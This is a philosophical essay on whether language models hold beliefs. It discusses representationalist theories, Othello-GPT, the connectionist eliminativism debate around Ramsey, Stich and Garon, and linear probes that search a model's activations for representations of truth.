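Interpretationists can credit a chatbot with a belief without knowing anything about how it works, but representationalists can't, because they take a belief to be an inner representation that has the right content and plays the right role in the believer's mind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most philosophers think a belief plays this role by typically leading people to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the belief were true, and by being taken for granted when they reason about anything it bears on.

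Other attitudes can have the same content as a belief, so the content of a representation isn't enough to show that a system believes it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that if an AI system represents a war, it matters a great deal whether the system believes the war has happened or has it as a goal.

### Sentences in the head

In 1975 Jerry Fodor proposed that these representations are sentences in a language of thought, an inner code with its own words and grammar. Philosophers often picture the theory with boxes. To believe that it is raining is to have a sentence with that meaning in one's "belief box", and to want rain is to have the same sentence in one's "desire box". A sentence is in the belief box if the mind uses it the way it uses beliefs, so the boxes needn't be places in the brain.

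Suppose Asha's belief box contains "the Lyon train leaves from platform 4" and her desire box contains "I catch the Lyon train". A process that responds only to the shapes of these sentences can produce "I go to platform 4", just as a computer can draw valid conclusions without understanding its symbols. Fodor thought this explained how a physical process could amount to reasoning.

His main arguments for the theory are that thought is productive and systematic. It is productive in that people can think any number of things they have never thought before. A finite brain can't have a ready-made state for each of them, so it must build thoughts out of reusable parts. Thought is systematic in that anyone who can think that Asha loves Ben can also think that Ben loves Asha. That would be a strange coincidence if the two thoughts had no parts in common. People who speak a language can ask closely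 related questions, while a tourist with a phrasebook may be able to ask only one of them.

In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that systematicity counts against neural networks, because a network without structured symbols would have no reason to be systematic, and a network with them would just be another way of building a language of thought. Language models handle "Ben loves Asha" about as well as "Asha loves Ben". The reversal curse is not an exception, since GPT-4 could reverse a fact when the fact was in its prompt. The curse limits what a model can retrieve from its weights, not what it can represent.

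There is also some evidence of how models put thoughts together. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues on models that read short texts about where people live. When a text put Greg in Italy, the model's internal states for "Greg" and "Italy" had matching values in one part of the activations, and the researchers could use these values to work out who lived where. The model therefore has reusable parts and a way of combining them, as Fodor's arguments require, though the result looks little like a written sentence. Chalmers doesn't think propositional attitudes require a language of thought. A mouse's inner map of its surroundings, for example, can also be right or wrong.

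If beliefs are stored sentences, they are separate states that can each cause behaviour on their own, an idea known as propositional modularity. A representationalist can reject Fodor's view that beliefs are sentences, but still has to explain what makes an inner state represent something.

### What makes a state a representation

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a map of Toronto to explain four conditions that he thinks are jointly sufficient for representation. The map carries information about the streets, its owner can use that information, using it lets the owner find his way under varying conditions, and the map is part of what causes him to do so. If the owner could only use the map to soak up spilled milk, it would represent nothing for him. The map also carries information about what ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink,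 because nothing the owner does depends on that information.

Philosophers disagree about which such conditions are essential, so in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (final version 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models satisfy each of the main theories.

Informational theories, such as Fred Dretske's, start from the fact that smoke carries information about fire. One can measure how much information a state Y carries about a feature X by how much it reduces uncertainty about X:

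I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the initial uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning Y. If a square on a game board is equally likely to be black, white or empty, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A state that reveals which of the three it is carries all 1.58 bits, while a state that reveals only whether the square is empty carries about 0.92 bits.

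Goldstein and Levinstein's test case is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet it usually predicted legal moves. Using only its activations, probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

Carrying information is not enough to make a state a representation, as the ink example shows. Dretske's strict definition of information also leaves no room for mistakes, because a state can't carry the information that a square is black unless the square is black. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents whatever it carried information about while the system was learning, so it can be wrong later.

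A probe might also find information that the model never uses. Perhaps Othello-GPT's activations record only the moves, and the probe has learned to work out the board from them. Fodor required a representation to have causal powers. Li's team tested for these by changing the activations so that the probe classified a square as a different colour. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to that position. This is much better evidence than the probe's accuracy, since a record of the moves alone would not explain it.

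On some causal theories, what a state represents depends instead on what caused it. A photograph shows one identical twin and not the other because that twin stood in front of the camera. Critics object that no cat ever caused a text-only model's states about cats. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and that the text then causes the states. They add that direct causation can't be necessary, because a barometer represents a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading and a drop in air pressure causes both.

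According to structural theories, a representation must be organised like the thing it represents, as a map is. Goldstein and Levinstein turn to experiments on GPT-3 by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick for evidence of such organisation. After seeing a few examples that matched names for reds with RGB values, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen, GPT-3 could match RGB values with names for blues. Because GPT-3 might have memorised these values from the web, Patel and Pavlick also tested it on a rotated version of the colour space, in which each colour had new numbers but the relations between colours were the same.

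Strictly speaking, this is evidence about GPT-3's answers, whereas the theory is about its inner states. Abdou and colleagues did examine the inner states of language models, and found that the similarities between states for colour words partly matched the similarities people see between colours. Even a perfect match would not establish what the states represent, since other things could have the same structure.

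Teleosemantic theories also require a history of selection. Toads have a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution preserved it because toads that had it caught more flies. In Karen Neander's view, that is why the state represents such objects. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training plays the same role in a language model as evolution does in toads, because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors. They see no reason why it should matter that evolution works on random mutations while a training program calculates which way to move each weight.

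It is harder to determine what training selected a state to track. In Othello, the list of moves completely determines the board, so a model that tracks the moves has what it needs to track the board. Text about the world can be false, as when most writers say that bats are blind. Othello-GPT is therefore an easy case, and its success doesn't show that a chatbot's states are about bats rather than what people write about them.

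Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the case for representation in language models is strong, though they also report results that point the other way. For instance, other researchers have suggested that Othello-GPT uses thousands of narrow rules of thumb, instead of a few general ones, to get from the board to its moves. Goldstein and Levinstein also accept that the conditions for representation come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them a little. Like Herrmann and Levinstein, they think it is easier to look for beliefs inside a model than in its behaviour.

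### Zebras without overcoats

A representation can't be necessary for every belief, or people would have far fewer beliefs than they seem to. Dennett's example is the belief that zebras don't wear overcoats in the wild. Nearly everyone agrees as soon as they hear it, and it would be odd to say that they didn't believe it until then. Yet hardly anyone had thought about it before, so it is unlikely that anyone had stored it. The same is true of endless similar beliefs, such as that zebras don't wear bowler hats or wetsuits.

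The usual reply is to divide beliefs into two kinds. An explicit belief has its own state that carries its content. A derived belief has no such state, but the believer can quickly infer it from explicit ones. For example, someone can infer that wild animals don't wear overcoats from the explicit beliefs that overcoats are a human garment and that nobody dresses wild animals. A dispositionalist will point out that having a derived belief is just being disposed to reach a certain conclusion. Representationalists can answer that this disposition counts as a belief only because it rests on explicit beliefs. The philosopher Robert Audi goes further and holds that, until the question comes up, people are only disposed to believe such things and do not yet believe them.

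### The chess program's queen

Dennett also described a case in which even the inference is missing. The designer of a chess program told him about a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the rival program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". If the designer's remark was true, the belief was tacit, meaning that the program operated in accordance with the belief's content although no state represented that content.

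Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes two ways this can happen. The program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if it finds no good move with the others. If its scoring rule was written for the later stages of the game, and so favours aggressive moves, few opening moves will score well and the program will soon reach the queen. Or the program might always try to control the centre of the board but do it badly, so that good opponents threaten its knights in a way that only a queen move can counter. The early queen moves then come as much from the opponents as from the program.

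Cummins denies that the program believes it should move its queen early, and would do so even if the programmer had written the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". The program would only carry out the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. The program does represent where the pieces are. It can use these representations as premises and correct them when the board changes, and Cummins takes both abilities to be necessary for belief.

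In his example, a novice appliance repairer believes that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, and infers that she should check the plug. An expert system, a program that imitates a specialist, may just run the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug". Both check the plug, but if the novice meets a battery-powered radio, she can see that her reason for checking doesn't apply, whereas the program has no such belief from which to work this out.

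Fodor could accept most of this, because he needed only the contents that a system reasons about to be explicit. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that any reasoner must follow some rules without representing them. In his story, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but demands that each rule of inference be added as a further premise, so the list of premises never ends.

The designer's remark is a handy description, but it makes a weak case for belief even by the standard of an interpretationist, who might accept it because it predicts the program's moves. "It tends to bring its queen out early" predicts those moves just as well. Attributing a belief also implies further predictions, for instance that the program would recommend early queen moves to a beginner and could explain what is good about them, and these are false.

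Cummins's distinction is harder to apply to a neural network. An ordinary program keeps its instructions separate from its data, but a language model has no database in which to look up the capital of France. The fact is somewhere in the model's weights. The network multiplies its inputs by these numbers, and in that respect they are more like instructions than data. The model has something it can use as a premise only when it computes activations that represent Paris as the capital.

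The weights also fail Cummins's condition about evidence, because they stay fixed while people use the model. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that to believe something, a person must be able to revise it in response to strong counter-evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can revise its view during a conversation. Its occurrent beliefs could then be genuine, even if the weights store only a representation that guides action and inference. A dispositionalist would also count how a model responds to evidence within a conversation, but she would have to add that the model retains none of the evidence once the conversation ends.

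### How much work it takes

The line between explicit and derived belief depends on what counts as having a content available. David Kirsh argued in 1990 that people have conflicting intuitions about this. He distinguished what he called the structural view, on which information is explicit if a distinct structure in the system carries it, from the process view, on which it is explicit if the system can readily use it.

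Kirsh preferred to measure explicitness by how much computation a system needs to get at the information. The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" pick out the same number, but most people have to do arithmetic before they can use the phrase. Someone who has memorised the powers of 5 does not, so the phrase is more explicit for her. By this measure, explicitness is a matter of degree and depends on who is using the information. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) proposes a compromise in which explicitness is also a matter of degree but still requires a suitable structure.

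Kirsh's measure suits language models well. A transformer puts every token through the same number of layers, so a model that can answer "Paris" straight away has computed the answer in a fixed number of steps. If it has to write out its reasoning first, the number of tokens it writes is a rough measure of the extra work.

But a model can answer quickly without having stored the answer. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers who traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku found it combining separately stored facts. A model that does this could name the capital of the state containing Dallas by recalling first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, before it writes a word. The result is about as explicit as a stored fact on the process view, but derived on the structural view.

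### What a list of beliefs would leave out

Chalmers divides a network's attitudes into occurrent and dispositional ones. He locates occurrent attitudes in the activations. Dispositional attitudes, which include standing beliefs, are any that the network can activate, however much work that takes, and he says the weights encode them. He wants researchers eventually to build a "thought logger", a program that would list a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change over time.

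He notes that the list might never end. A system that believes that Paris is the capital of France arguably also believes that either Paris is the capital of France or the moon is made of cheese, and the same goes for any other claim placed after the "or". He suggests logging only occurrent attitudes, or only the most important ones.

Critics in an online discussion of Chalmers's paper replied that the endless list is a sign of a deeper problem, which is that the log leaves out a difference that matters for predicting what networks will do. Two networks might both output yes for the sentence about Paris and the moon, one because it has stored that sentence and the other because it retrieves the fact that Paris is the capital and then applies a general method for handling "or". The log would have the same entry for both. Yet if an engineer removed the fact that Paris is the capital from each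 network, only the one with the stored sentence would still output yes.

One could list only attitudes that a network can activate with less than a certain amount of computation. The critics found this unattractive, because any limit would be arbitrary and describing the network's circuits directly would be simpler. Chalmers has a partial answer, since he also suggests logging the mechanism behind each attitude, and he thinks explanations in terms of beliefs supplement those in terms of algorithms. The two networks also differ in what they are disposed to do once they have forgotten the fact. A dispositionalist can therefore recognise the difference between them too, if she counts how a belief depends on other beliefs as part of the pattern.

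### An hour of reasoning

The amount of work needed to derive a claim matters most when it is large. Suppose two language models are asked about a true but obscure theorem about prime numbers. One has read the theorem and states it at once. The other has never come across it but knows enough mathematics to prove it after an hour of reasoning, which takes 180,000 passes through the network at 50 tokens a second. Which of them believed the theorem before being asked?

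If a standing belief is anything that a system can make occurrent, then both models believed the theorem, but the second also believed every other theorem it could prove in an hour, including those it would have bet against. A mathematician who spends a morning proving a theorem was able to prove it before she started, yet we say that she was wondering whether it was true, not that she already believed it.

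For a representationalist, the first model is the better candidate for believing the theorem, because its weights already encoded it. The second model had only the premises. It could infer the theorem from them, but not readily, so the theorem does not count as a derived belief, unlike the point about zebras.

Dispositionalists should reach the same verdict on the second model, for a different reason. Before the hour is up, it does not act as if the theorem were true. It expresses uncertainty about the theorem, won't rely on it in another proof, and would accept a bet against it at good enough odds. The belief about zebras, by contrast, guides people before they have considered it. An illustrator who draws a herd of zebras leaves out the overcoats without working anything out. The limit on computation therefore has a justification that it lacked in Chalmers's log, since a content that takes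 too long to reach can't influence what a system does in the meantime.

There is no exact point at which an answer takes too much work to count as something a person already believed. Most people remember that 7 × 8 is 56, and few would say they believed 17 × 24 to be 408 before working it out, but it is less clear whether they already believed 12 × 15 to be 180. A dispositionalist can treat this as an in-between case, and Kirsh's measure would place it partway along a scale.

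A quick answer doesn't guarantee belief either. The first model may have learned the theorem only as a string of words. If it can't say what follows from the theorem or recognise a counterexample to a false version of it, it has little more than a habit of reciting a sentence. The second model can probably do both once it has its proof. But the proof exists only in that conversation. Unless developers train the model on it, the next instance will be just as unsure of the theorem at first and will need another hour to work it out.

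## The argument that distributed networks contain no beliefs

Anyone who says that a model believed a theorem because its weights already encoded it assumes that the theorem can be distinguished, at least in principle, from everything else in the weights. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that many neural networks store nothing that can be separated out like this. They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, nobody has ever believed anything.

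Philosophers call this sort of position eliminativism. Most of us are eliminativists about witches, and chemists since Lavoisier have been eliminativists about phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped from things as they burned. The argument for eliminativism about belief goes as follows:

1. Common sense takes beliefs to be separate states, each with its own meaning and each able to cause behaviour on its own.
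2. Networks of a certain kind, which use distributed encoding, have no such states.
3. So if networks of that kind are the right account of human belief and memory, there are no beliefs.

The conclusion that people have no beliefs depends on human minds being networks of this kind. Ramsey and his co-authors didn't claim that they are, and thought it was too early to tell. They also noticed that anyone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can run the argument backwards and conclude that human minds are not such networks. They expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to do this.

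Rejecting a premise because the conclusion seems false is harder to justify for a language model. We know that the model is a neural network, and few people are certain from the outset that it has beliefs. If the first premise is correct and the model stores information as the second describes, we should conclude that it has no beliefs.

### Clouseau's two reasons

Ramsey and colleagues call the picture in the first premise propositional modularity. They think the way we talk about forgetting reflects it. If Henry wakes from a nap and no longer remembers that he hid the car keys in the refrigerator, we can easily suppose that he has forgotten nothing else. So we seem to think of beliefs as things that people can gain or lose one at a time.

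Another of their examples concerns Inspector Clouseau. A butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief is enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. People ordinarily accept that he may have thought only of the train, only of the hotel, or of both, and assume that there is normally a fact about which it was. On this view, Clouseau can hold a belief that supports his conclusion without using it to reach that conclusion.

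### Networks A and B

The second premise applies only to networks that meet three conditions. First, they store each item across many weights, and each weight helps store many items. Second, their individual inner units don't stand for anything we could name, which makes them "subsymbolic", a term from Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). Third, their builders intend them as accounts of thinking itself. If a network only described how the brain implements a memory full of stored sentences, the sentences would still exist, just as a document on a computer still exists when someone looks at the chips.

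As an illustration, Ramsey and colleagues trained a tiny network, Network A, to judge 16 sentences about animals. It had 16 input units, 4 hidden units between input and output, and 1 output unit. This makes 68 weights and 5 biases (the extra number b in the formula for a unit), so 73 numbers had to hold everything the network learned. Eight of the inputs coded the animal and the other eight coded the feature:

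| Sentence | Animal | Feature | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have legs | 11000011 | 00111100 | 1 |
| Cats have fleas | 11001100 | 00111111 | 1 |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | 0 |

Ten of the sentences were true and six were false. Training stopped when the network's output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It then got two new sentences right, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

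Network A stores the information that dogs have fur in the sense that it gives the right answer, but no part of it is reserved for that fact. Every answer depends on many weights and hidden units, each of which also affects its answers to many other sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition caused a particular answer.

Network A may have accepted "Cats have legs" because of "Dogs have legs", having learned to give the same answers for cats and dogs about fur, paws and fleas. Or it may have relied on "Cats have fleas", since the code for legs is the code for fleas with two of the 1s changed to 0s. If Clouseau had reached this conclusion, we would expect him to have inferred it from one of these facts or both. In Network A, training on both sentences adjusted many of the same weights. Ramsey and colleagues hold that there is no further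 fact about which stored proposition was responsible.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". In older computer models of memory, which stored facts as labelled links in a diagram, one could point to the link that held the extra fact. Networks A and B differed in many places, and none of the differences looked like a belief about fish. They added that countless other networks could store the fact that dogs have fur, and that these networks would have nothing in common that could be described in terms of network theory. In everyday life, by contrast, people group others by what they believe and use these groups to predict what they will do.

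The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because two networks that learned exactly the same 16 sentences would also differ nearly everywhere if they started from different random weights. A better test would be to look for a change to the trained Network A that makes it accept "Fish have eggs" without changing its other answers. Any such change would be a candidate for the stored belief, even if it altered all 73 numbers.

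### Does common sense care about the wiring?

Interpretationists can reject the first premise. If having beliefs consists in behaving in ways that the intentional stance predicts, no discovery about our brains could show that we lack them, as long as we kept behaving as we do. Stich recognises in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991) that this view avoids the argument's conclusion, and he attributes the view to Dennett, at least in some of his writings. Dispositionalists can respond in the same way.

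Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thinks it gives up too much to deny that beliefs are inner causes of behaviour, because people do regard them that way. She imagines a robot that acts just like a person because Martian scientists are moving its limbs and mouth by remote control. We could predict what it does by attributing beliefs to it, but these would not be its own beliefs, since they wouldn't cause its behaviour.

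Egan denies only that common sense includes any view about how these inner causes are built. By about age six, children are good at explaining what people do by what they believe and want, but there is no evidence that children or adults have views about whether each belief occupies a separate structure in the brain. Egan therefore accepts something like propositional modularity as a description of beliefs, but doesn't think it settles what scientists should find at a lower level.

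She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in heredity even though its chemical structure may have no distinct role in biochemistry. The example is unfortunate, because the disease comes from a change to a single letter of DNA, which is about as distinct as a chemical cause can be. A vinyl record is a better example. The groove has no separate sections for the trumpet and the flute, since its shape at every moment combines the two, yet it could still be the trumpet and not the flute that woke the baby.

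Even so, Egan can't ignore the second premise altogether. If Clouseau relied on his belief about the train on Tuesday and his belief about the hotel on Wednesday, something in him must have differed between the two days. The common-sense view doesn't require us to know what it was. But if no difference in his brain could correspond to it, his beliefs would not be the separate causes that Egan agrees we take them to be.

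### Where separate states might be

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might store propositions separately in some unnoticed way. A word processor, for example, may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, yet someone who knew the system well could erase that sentence alone. They admitted that finding such a hidden arrangement in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but thought that critics had to show that one was likely to exist.

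Some critics suggested looking for beliefs in the network's activations. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and every other sentence produces its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last much longer than these patterns. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, whereas a network has a pattern only while it processes the sentence, and has only one pattern at a time.

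The philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested roughly that a standing belief is the network's disposition to produce a pattern of activation. This disposition lasts after the pattern is gone. But Ramsey and colleagues objected that in a distributed network one can't separate it from the network's other dispositions, so it can't be active in one inference and idle in another.

Egan sees no reason to demand a single account of standing and occurrent beliefs. Those who believe in stored sentences don't have a single account either, since they treat beliefs like the one about zebras and overcoats as dispositions. So an occurrent belief could be a pattern of activation, and the standing belief could be whatever in the weights produces it. Clouseau's belief about the hotel would then play a part in an inference if its pattern occurred during the inference, and not otherwise. Network A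 could never show this difference, because it goes directly from a sentence to a verdict, without using one stored fact to reach another.

Stich reports that Andy Clark proposed identifying causes by asking what would have happened without them. Someone who sees a car crash and calls an ambulance would not have called if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she would still have called if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. By this test, the first belief caused the call and the second did not, regardless of how her brain stores them.

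Stich answered with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau became suspicious because he believed that the train had stopped running. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and come to the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that his belief about the train did not cause his suspicion.

One could repair the test by removing the belief about the train while keeping the belief about the hotel idle, as it was in the actual case. If Clouseau no longer reached his conclusion, the belief about the train caused it. Nobody can do this to a person, but engineers can hold parts of a network fixed while they change others. They would still have to remove one belief and nothing else, which is impossible if the second premise is true.

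Forster and Saidel (1994) took Ramsey and colleagues to assume that if several facts share the same weights, a network can't use one of them without using them all. In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, they built a network as a counterexample. According to Egan, one can add or delete a single representation in this network, although the network stores it in a distributed way.

An even simpler case shows how this is possible. Imagine a unit that multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds up the results. It has to learn two "facts", that the answer to (1, 1) is 4 and that the answer to (1, −1) is 2. The weights 3 and 1 achieve this:

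3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4

3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2

Both weights contribute to both answers, so neither weight belongs to either fact. But we can also write the weights as a sum:

(3, 1) = (2, 2) + (1, −1)

For the first input, (2, 2) gives 4 and (1, −1) gives 0. For the second, (2, 2) gives 0 and (1, −1) gives 2. Each part holds one fact and adds nothing to the output for the other. If an engineer subtracts (1, −1), the unit loses the second fact but still outputs 4 for the first input, even though both weights have changed.

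Ramsey replied to Forster and Saidel that the causally separate features of their network were not truly distributed, and that its distributed features were not separate. Common sense doesn't require each belief to have its own weights, so the same objection to the unit with two weights seems to fail if the parts of a sum can be separate causes. Ramsey was more inclined to accept Forster and Saidel's response to his other complaint, that networks which store the same fact have nothing in common.

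A more serious limitation is that a unit with two inputs can hold only two facts of this kind. If it has to learn more, an engineer generally can't remove one fact without disturbing at least one other. The hidden units of a real network add further complications. Stored facts may therefore be more or less separate, and we can't tell how separate they are just from the fact that they share weights.

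### Thoughts without parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against networks is about the parts of a single thought, not about whether one belief is separate from another. They argued that nothing would ensure that a network without reusable symbols is systematic, meaning able to recombine those parts into related thoughts.

Network A has only some of this ability. It can combine any of its animals with any of its features, but training on "Dogs have fleas" doesn't prepare it for "Fleas have dogs". The first eight inputs and the last eight have separate weights, so what it learned about fleas as a feature is useless when fleas are the subject.

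Martin Davies turned the lack of reusable parts into a second argument for eliminativism. Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can infer that each is unmarried. Davies held that, according to common sense, the same inner state is at work in both inferences: her grasp of what a bachelor is. In one of Smolensky's networks, the pattern for coffee in a cup has only a family resemblance to the pattern for coffee in a jar. By Davies's standard, a creature that worked like this would not be a thinker. Egan answers, as before, that common sense includes no view about how people's grasp of a concept works inside.

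Others denied that networks must lack structure. *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (Chater and Oaksford, 1990) pointed to many attempts to give networks structured representations. *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich, 1994) reported Clark's view that a network might acquire systematic thought by learning a public language, which is itself systematic, though Clark admitted that this was only a possibility.

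Language models have made Clark's suggestion much more plausible, since they learn mostly from text yet handle such recombinations well. They also avoid Network A's limitation, because a transformer applies the same weights to a word wherever it occurs in a sentence. Fodor could still reply that such a model has learned symbols and so has a language of thought. But this would count against the eliminativist argument, because a model with reusable symbols for Greg and Italy has at least the components for a separate state meaning that Greg lives in Italy.

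### From a false theory to no beliefs

If both premises are true and human memory does work like Network A, then common sense is wrong about beliefs, but it doesn't follow that there are none. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, not that the planets don't exist. Lavoisier, by contrast, did show that there is no phlogiston.

Ramsey and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers have no general rule for telling these cases apart. The decision depends on judging whether anything in the new theory is similar enough to what the old theory described, and they judge that nothing in a distributed network is similar enough to a belief. William Lycan, whom they quote, was prepared to give up large parts of the common-sense theory and still say that "belief" refers to some inner state that carries information. They object that, by his standard, we would also have to say that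 phlogiston exists and is oxygen.

In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on Smolensky, Stich had already drawn the eliminativist conclusion, but by 1991 he had changed his mind. He now thought that whether the conclusion follows depends on how words come to refer to things. If "belief" refers to whatever fits most of what common sense says about beliefs, it refers to nothing if most of that is false. If it refers to whatever lies at the start of a chain of people using the word, it can still refer even when much of what common sense says is false. Stich suspected that our intuitions about reference don't settle the matter when a theory is as wrong as eliminativists say this one is. If so, "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false.

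Stich also argued that the claim would be uninteresting even if it were true, because our intuitions pick out just one of many possible ways of matching words to things, and on some of the others "believes" would still apply to people. If he is right, there is little point in asking whether a language model's states should be called beliefs, and we learn more by finding out which of the properties we expect of beliefs those states have.

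Paul and Patricia Churchland, by contrast, welcomed eliminativism. Matthew Brown, a former doctoral student of Paul Churchland's, explains Churchland's alternative to beliefs in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), on the Blog of the APA. A network that learns to classify faces as male or female acquires something like a map of possible faces, with many more dimensions than a paper map. Similar faces are close together on this map, and ambiguous ones are near the border between the male and female regions. For Churchland, concepts are regions of such maps, and thinking is the transformation of one pattern of activation into another.

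Brown thinks this account also fits language models, and that their maps contain some knowledge of the world, although the models get it second-hand through text. He criticises people who deny that these models can know or reason on the assumption that reasoning must proceed in something like sentences. So an eliminativist about belief can still hold that a language model has knowledge. Churchland doesn't consider the absence of separate beliefs a defect in a network, since he doesn't think that people have them either.

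### Clouseau inside a language model

Suppose that developers train a language model on documents from which it learns that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. It then reads the butler's story and concludes that he is lying. For the second premise to fail here, researchers would need to find something like this:

- **A removable pattern in the weights.** Without it, the model no longer has the fact about the hotel and can't use it in reasoning, but it keeps the fact about the train and nearly everything else. The pattern may be spread over billions of weights.
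- **A meaningful state in the activations.** When the model uses the fact, some state must represent that the hotel is closed. It isn't enough for the model to have one state for "hotel" and another for "closed", because it could have both while reading that the hotel is open and the station is closed.
- **A difference between runs.** In some runs, this state should occur and help to produce the conclusion. In others it should be absent, and removing the stored fact should then make no difference.

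A direction in the activations that separated true sentences from false ones would not meet these conditions by itself, because the model would use the same direction for every sentence. Editing the weights so that the model calls the hotel open would also not be enough if the model still reasoned as though the hotel were closed.

The experiments in which Claude 3.5 Haiku combined separately stored facts already provide some evidence of this kind. If the model reaches "Austin" by way of the fact that Dallas is in Texas, it makes sense to ask whether that fact played a part in the answer. The model may also associate Dallas directly with Austin, because people often mention the two cities together. It would then have two routes to the same conclusion, as Clouseau does, and researchers could try blocking each in turn.

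They might find that one route alone produced the answer, or that both contributed. They might instead find thousands of small influences, none meaningful on its own, much like the narrow rules of thumb that some researchers attribute to Othello-GPT. In that case, the second premise would be true of that answer, though it could still be false of the model's other answers.

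## Looking for belief in a model's activations

The model that reads the butler's story could represent the hotel as closed even while reading a lie, so for the model to believe this, something must also mark whether it takes the content to be true. Most researchers who look for belief inside language models have searched for this mark instead of looking for each proposition separately.

Herrmann and Levinstein picture a language model's belief as an internal tag that labels a sentence true or false, or gives it a degree of confidence. The model then uses the tag to produce its output. The tag would play much the same role as Fodor's belief box. Anyone who could read it would know what the model believed without having to ask, which would be useful if the model might lie.

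### Training a probe

To find such a tag, researchers usually train a probe. They collect many short sentences, about half true ("Paris is in France") and half false ("Paris is in Egypt"). They run each one through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, which can draw on information from the whole sentence. This gives a list of several thousand numbers per sentence. The probe is given this list and the label "true" or "false", without the sentence.

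A linear probe multiplies each number in a model's activations by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the sum measures how far a sentence's activations lie along it. Researchers train the probe by choosing a direction that puts true sentences towards one end and false ones towards the other. They then test it on new topics, because a probe trained only on sentences about cities may rely on a pattern specific to that topic.

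Suppose the activations for each sentence were only two numbers, x and y, and the first four sentences in the table below were the training set. The true sentences average (4, 2) and the false ones (0, 0). One simple method takes the difference between the averages as the direction, here (4, 2), so a sentence scores 4x + 2y. The point halfway between the averages is (2, 1), which scores 10, so the probe labels any sentence that scores above 10 as true.

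| Sentence | (x, y) | Score | Probe | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (5, 2) | 24 | true | yes |
| Cairo is in Egypt | (3, 2) | 16 | true | yes |
| Paris is in Egypt | (1, 0) | 4 | false | yes |
| Cairo is in France | (−1, 0) | −4 | false | yes |
| Copper is a metal | (4, 3) | 22 | true | yes |
| Copper is a gas | (0, 0) | 0 | false | yes |
| Paris is not in Egypt | (1, 2) | 8 | false | no |
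| Paris is not in France | (5, 0) | 20 | true | no |

The probe classifies the sentences about copper correctly, although it was trained only on sentences about cities, but it fails on both sentences with "not". In this invented model, y is high whenever the sentence is true, while x is high whenever the two nouns belong together, with or without "not". Both separated true sentences from false ones perfectly in the training set, but x differed more between the two groups, so the probe gave x twice the weight of y. A probe that used only y would have classified all eight sentences correctly.

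A probe's success on new topics therefore shows only that it has found something that correlates with truth in the sentences tested. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether a state like this is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

### Accuracy and the missing "not"

A state is accurate if the probe's readings of it are mostly correct on subjects where the model should know the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because we attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. They also appeal to Davidson's principle of charity, under which someone interpreting an unknown language assumes that its speakers are mostly right. The interpreter therefore starts with subjects where that is likely, such as whether it is raining,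 rather than with monetary policy.

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell judged their probe by its accuracy alone. They labelled sentences about six subjects, including animals, cities and chemical elements, as true or false, then trained the probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. The probe was a small neural network, so it could combine activations in more complicated ways than a linear probe can. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model.

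Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the sentences included "Penguins can fly" but never "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negations, the probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing would give about 50%. Training the probe on other negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

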